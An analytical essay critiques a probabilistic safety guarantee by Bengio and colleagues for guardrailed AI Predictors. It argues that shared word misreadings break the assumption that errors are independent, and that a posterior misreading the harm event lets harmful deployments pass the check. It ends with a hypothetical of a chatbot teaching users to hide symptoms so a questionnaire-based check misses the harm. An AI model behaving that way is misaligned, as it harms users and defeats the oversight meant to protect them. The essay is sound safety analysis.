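The chatbot example is meant to show how rare such coordination is. Bengio and colleagues suppose that the harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

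$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They call this a heuristic and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny number does depend on it. A Predictor could make all 10,000 errors just by misreading "severe". If half of the Predictors that make any given error do so because they misread the word, then 0.5% of the band makes every error. If only one Predictor in a million misreads it, the fraction that makes every error is still at least $10^{-6}$, which exceeds the heuristic's figure by a factor of $10^{19{,}994}$.

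The probability of a harm depends on how many independent mistakes it requires, not how many wrong answers it involves. If each mistake has a 1% chance, a harm that requires misreading only "severe" would have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and one that requires misreading five unrelated words would have a probability of $10^{-10}$, even if both involved 10,000 approvals.

The mathematical appendix does not rule out this problem. Bengio and colleagues define the coordination that a harm requires by the number of independent errors. They also warn that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along "flat, high-volume directions", changes that many Predictors in a band share and that add little to the loss. A misread word is a plausible example. A neural network tends to reuse its representation of a word in different sentences, so one flaw in that representation can change many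 answers at once. No one knows how common such flaws would be in a Predictor.

A shared misreading also fits neither of the cases that the safety argument describes. Bengio and colleagues treat reliably producing an unlikely outcome as a sign of intention, and their theorem does not cover harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes". Misreading "severe" is an honest mistake, but its effects are coordinated, much as a scale that reads 2 kg too low underestimates the weight of every parcel.

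Training could make the mistake more common without rewarding any harm. A network may learn the most frequent use of a word before it learns the exceptions. Many Predictors could then share the same narrow reading of "severe" partway through training, even if most later lost it. The theorem covers every step of training, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ would have to be large enough to allow for this.

### How far the authors' reply answers this

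Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix C.4 that a systematic misreading aligned with $H$ would be dangerous. They reply that such a misreading must then be rare within the loss bands, and that training must not make it much more common. This reply restates the theorem's assumptions, so it can't be evidence for them.

They also expect the misreading to conflict with paraphrases, entailments and contradictions, and so to increase the training loss. This reply is strong if the Predictor misreads "severe" only in safety queries, because it would then answer the guardrail's question differently from an ordinary question with the same meaning. The reply is much weaker if the Predictor misreads the word and its synonyms everywhere, because consistency tests can't detect a consistent misreading.

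Evidence about the world helps prevent a consistent misreading. Doctors' notes describe many people who were severely ill at home, so a well-trained Predictor would probably learn that "severe" doesn't require a hospital. Records would offer less protection against misreading questions about a new kind of harm, such as a form of dependence that only chatbots cause.

The design also requires training to give safety queries a minimum share of the weight. If the posterior reflects the correct meaning of "severe", a Predictor that misreads the word will have a higher loss on those queries, but the effect on the average loss depends on their share of the weight. If that share is 1% and the misreading adds 1 bit of loss to each safety query, the average loss rises by only 0.01 bits.

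The reply therefore makes some shared misreadings unlikely, especially those that ordinary records contradict. It doesn't restore an estimate anywhere near $10^{-20{,}000}$, because it gives no reason to think the errors are independent. A more realistic estimate would start with how often Predictors misread an important word.

Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow ranges of loss for dangerous Predictors, which could refute the claim that they are rare but couldn't prove it. A simpler experiment would test directly whether errors on different questions are independent. Researchers could train 1,000 small Predictors from different random starting points and ask each two safety questions that share a key word. If each question has a 1% error rate, about ten Predictors will get the first question wrong. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 10% chance that any of those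 ten also gets the second wrong, but if they come from a shared misreading of the key word, most of the ten will.

### When the posterior misreads the harm event

So far the posterior has read $H$ correctly and the Predictor has departed from it. But the definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the posterior's own probability for $H$. Leaving aside some technical limits, the residual risk of a Predictor $Q$ is

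$$\operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{deploy } Q \text{ with its guardrail}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{never answer})$$

If "severe" means "requiring a hospital" under the posterior $P_n$, a Predictor that uses the same meaning matches its target, so training doesn't correct it. It also doesn't count as dangerous under the theorem if hospital admissions stay rare, no matter what happens to users at home.

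Suppose that deployment raises the probability of the harm the designers meant from 0.001 to 0.5, while the probability that enough users need a hospital stays at 0.001. On the intended reading, the log-odds of $H$ rise by 6.9. If the posterior gives the hospital reading a weight of 0.99, its probability for $H$ rises only from 0.001 to about 0.006, and the log-odds rise by 1.8. If the limit on this rise is 2, the deployment counts as safe. The theorem is still correct, but it applies to a different event from the one the designers meant.

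More computing power would only bring the Predictor closer to this posterior. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is a separate question. They treat that question mainly as one of having enough data about the hazards. But a posterior based on plenty of data about delusions could predict them accurately without counting them under $H$.

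Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about training. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior itself. But this result also measures safety by the posterior's probability for $H$, so it has the same gap.

Bengio and colleagues describe their arguments for accuracy and safety as independent, and they don't list understanding language among the four ingredients of the safety case. Elsewhere they write that the safety guarantees rely on the Predictor having enough data to generalize meanings correctly. The second description is more accurate, since the theorem can hold for whatever meaning $H$ has under the posterior, but it protects users only if that meaning includes the harm the designers wanted to prevent.

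Designers could make a misreading less likely by defining $H$ in terms of something measurable, such as users' scores on a standard questionnaire that clinicians give them every month. A score would leave less room for misreading than the word "severe". But the guarantee would cover only what the questionnaire detects, and a chatbot that taught its users to hide their symptoms could harm them without raising their scores.
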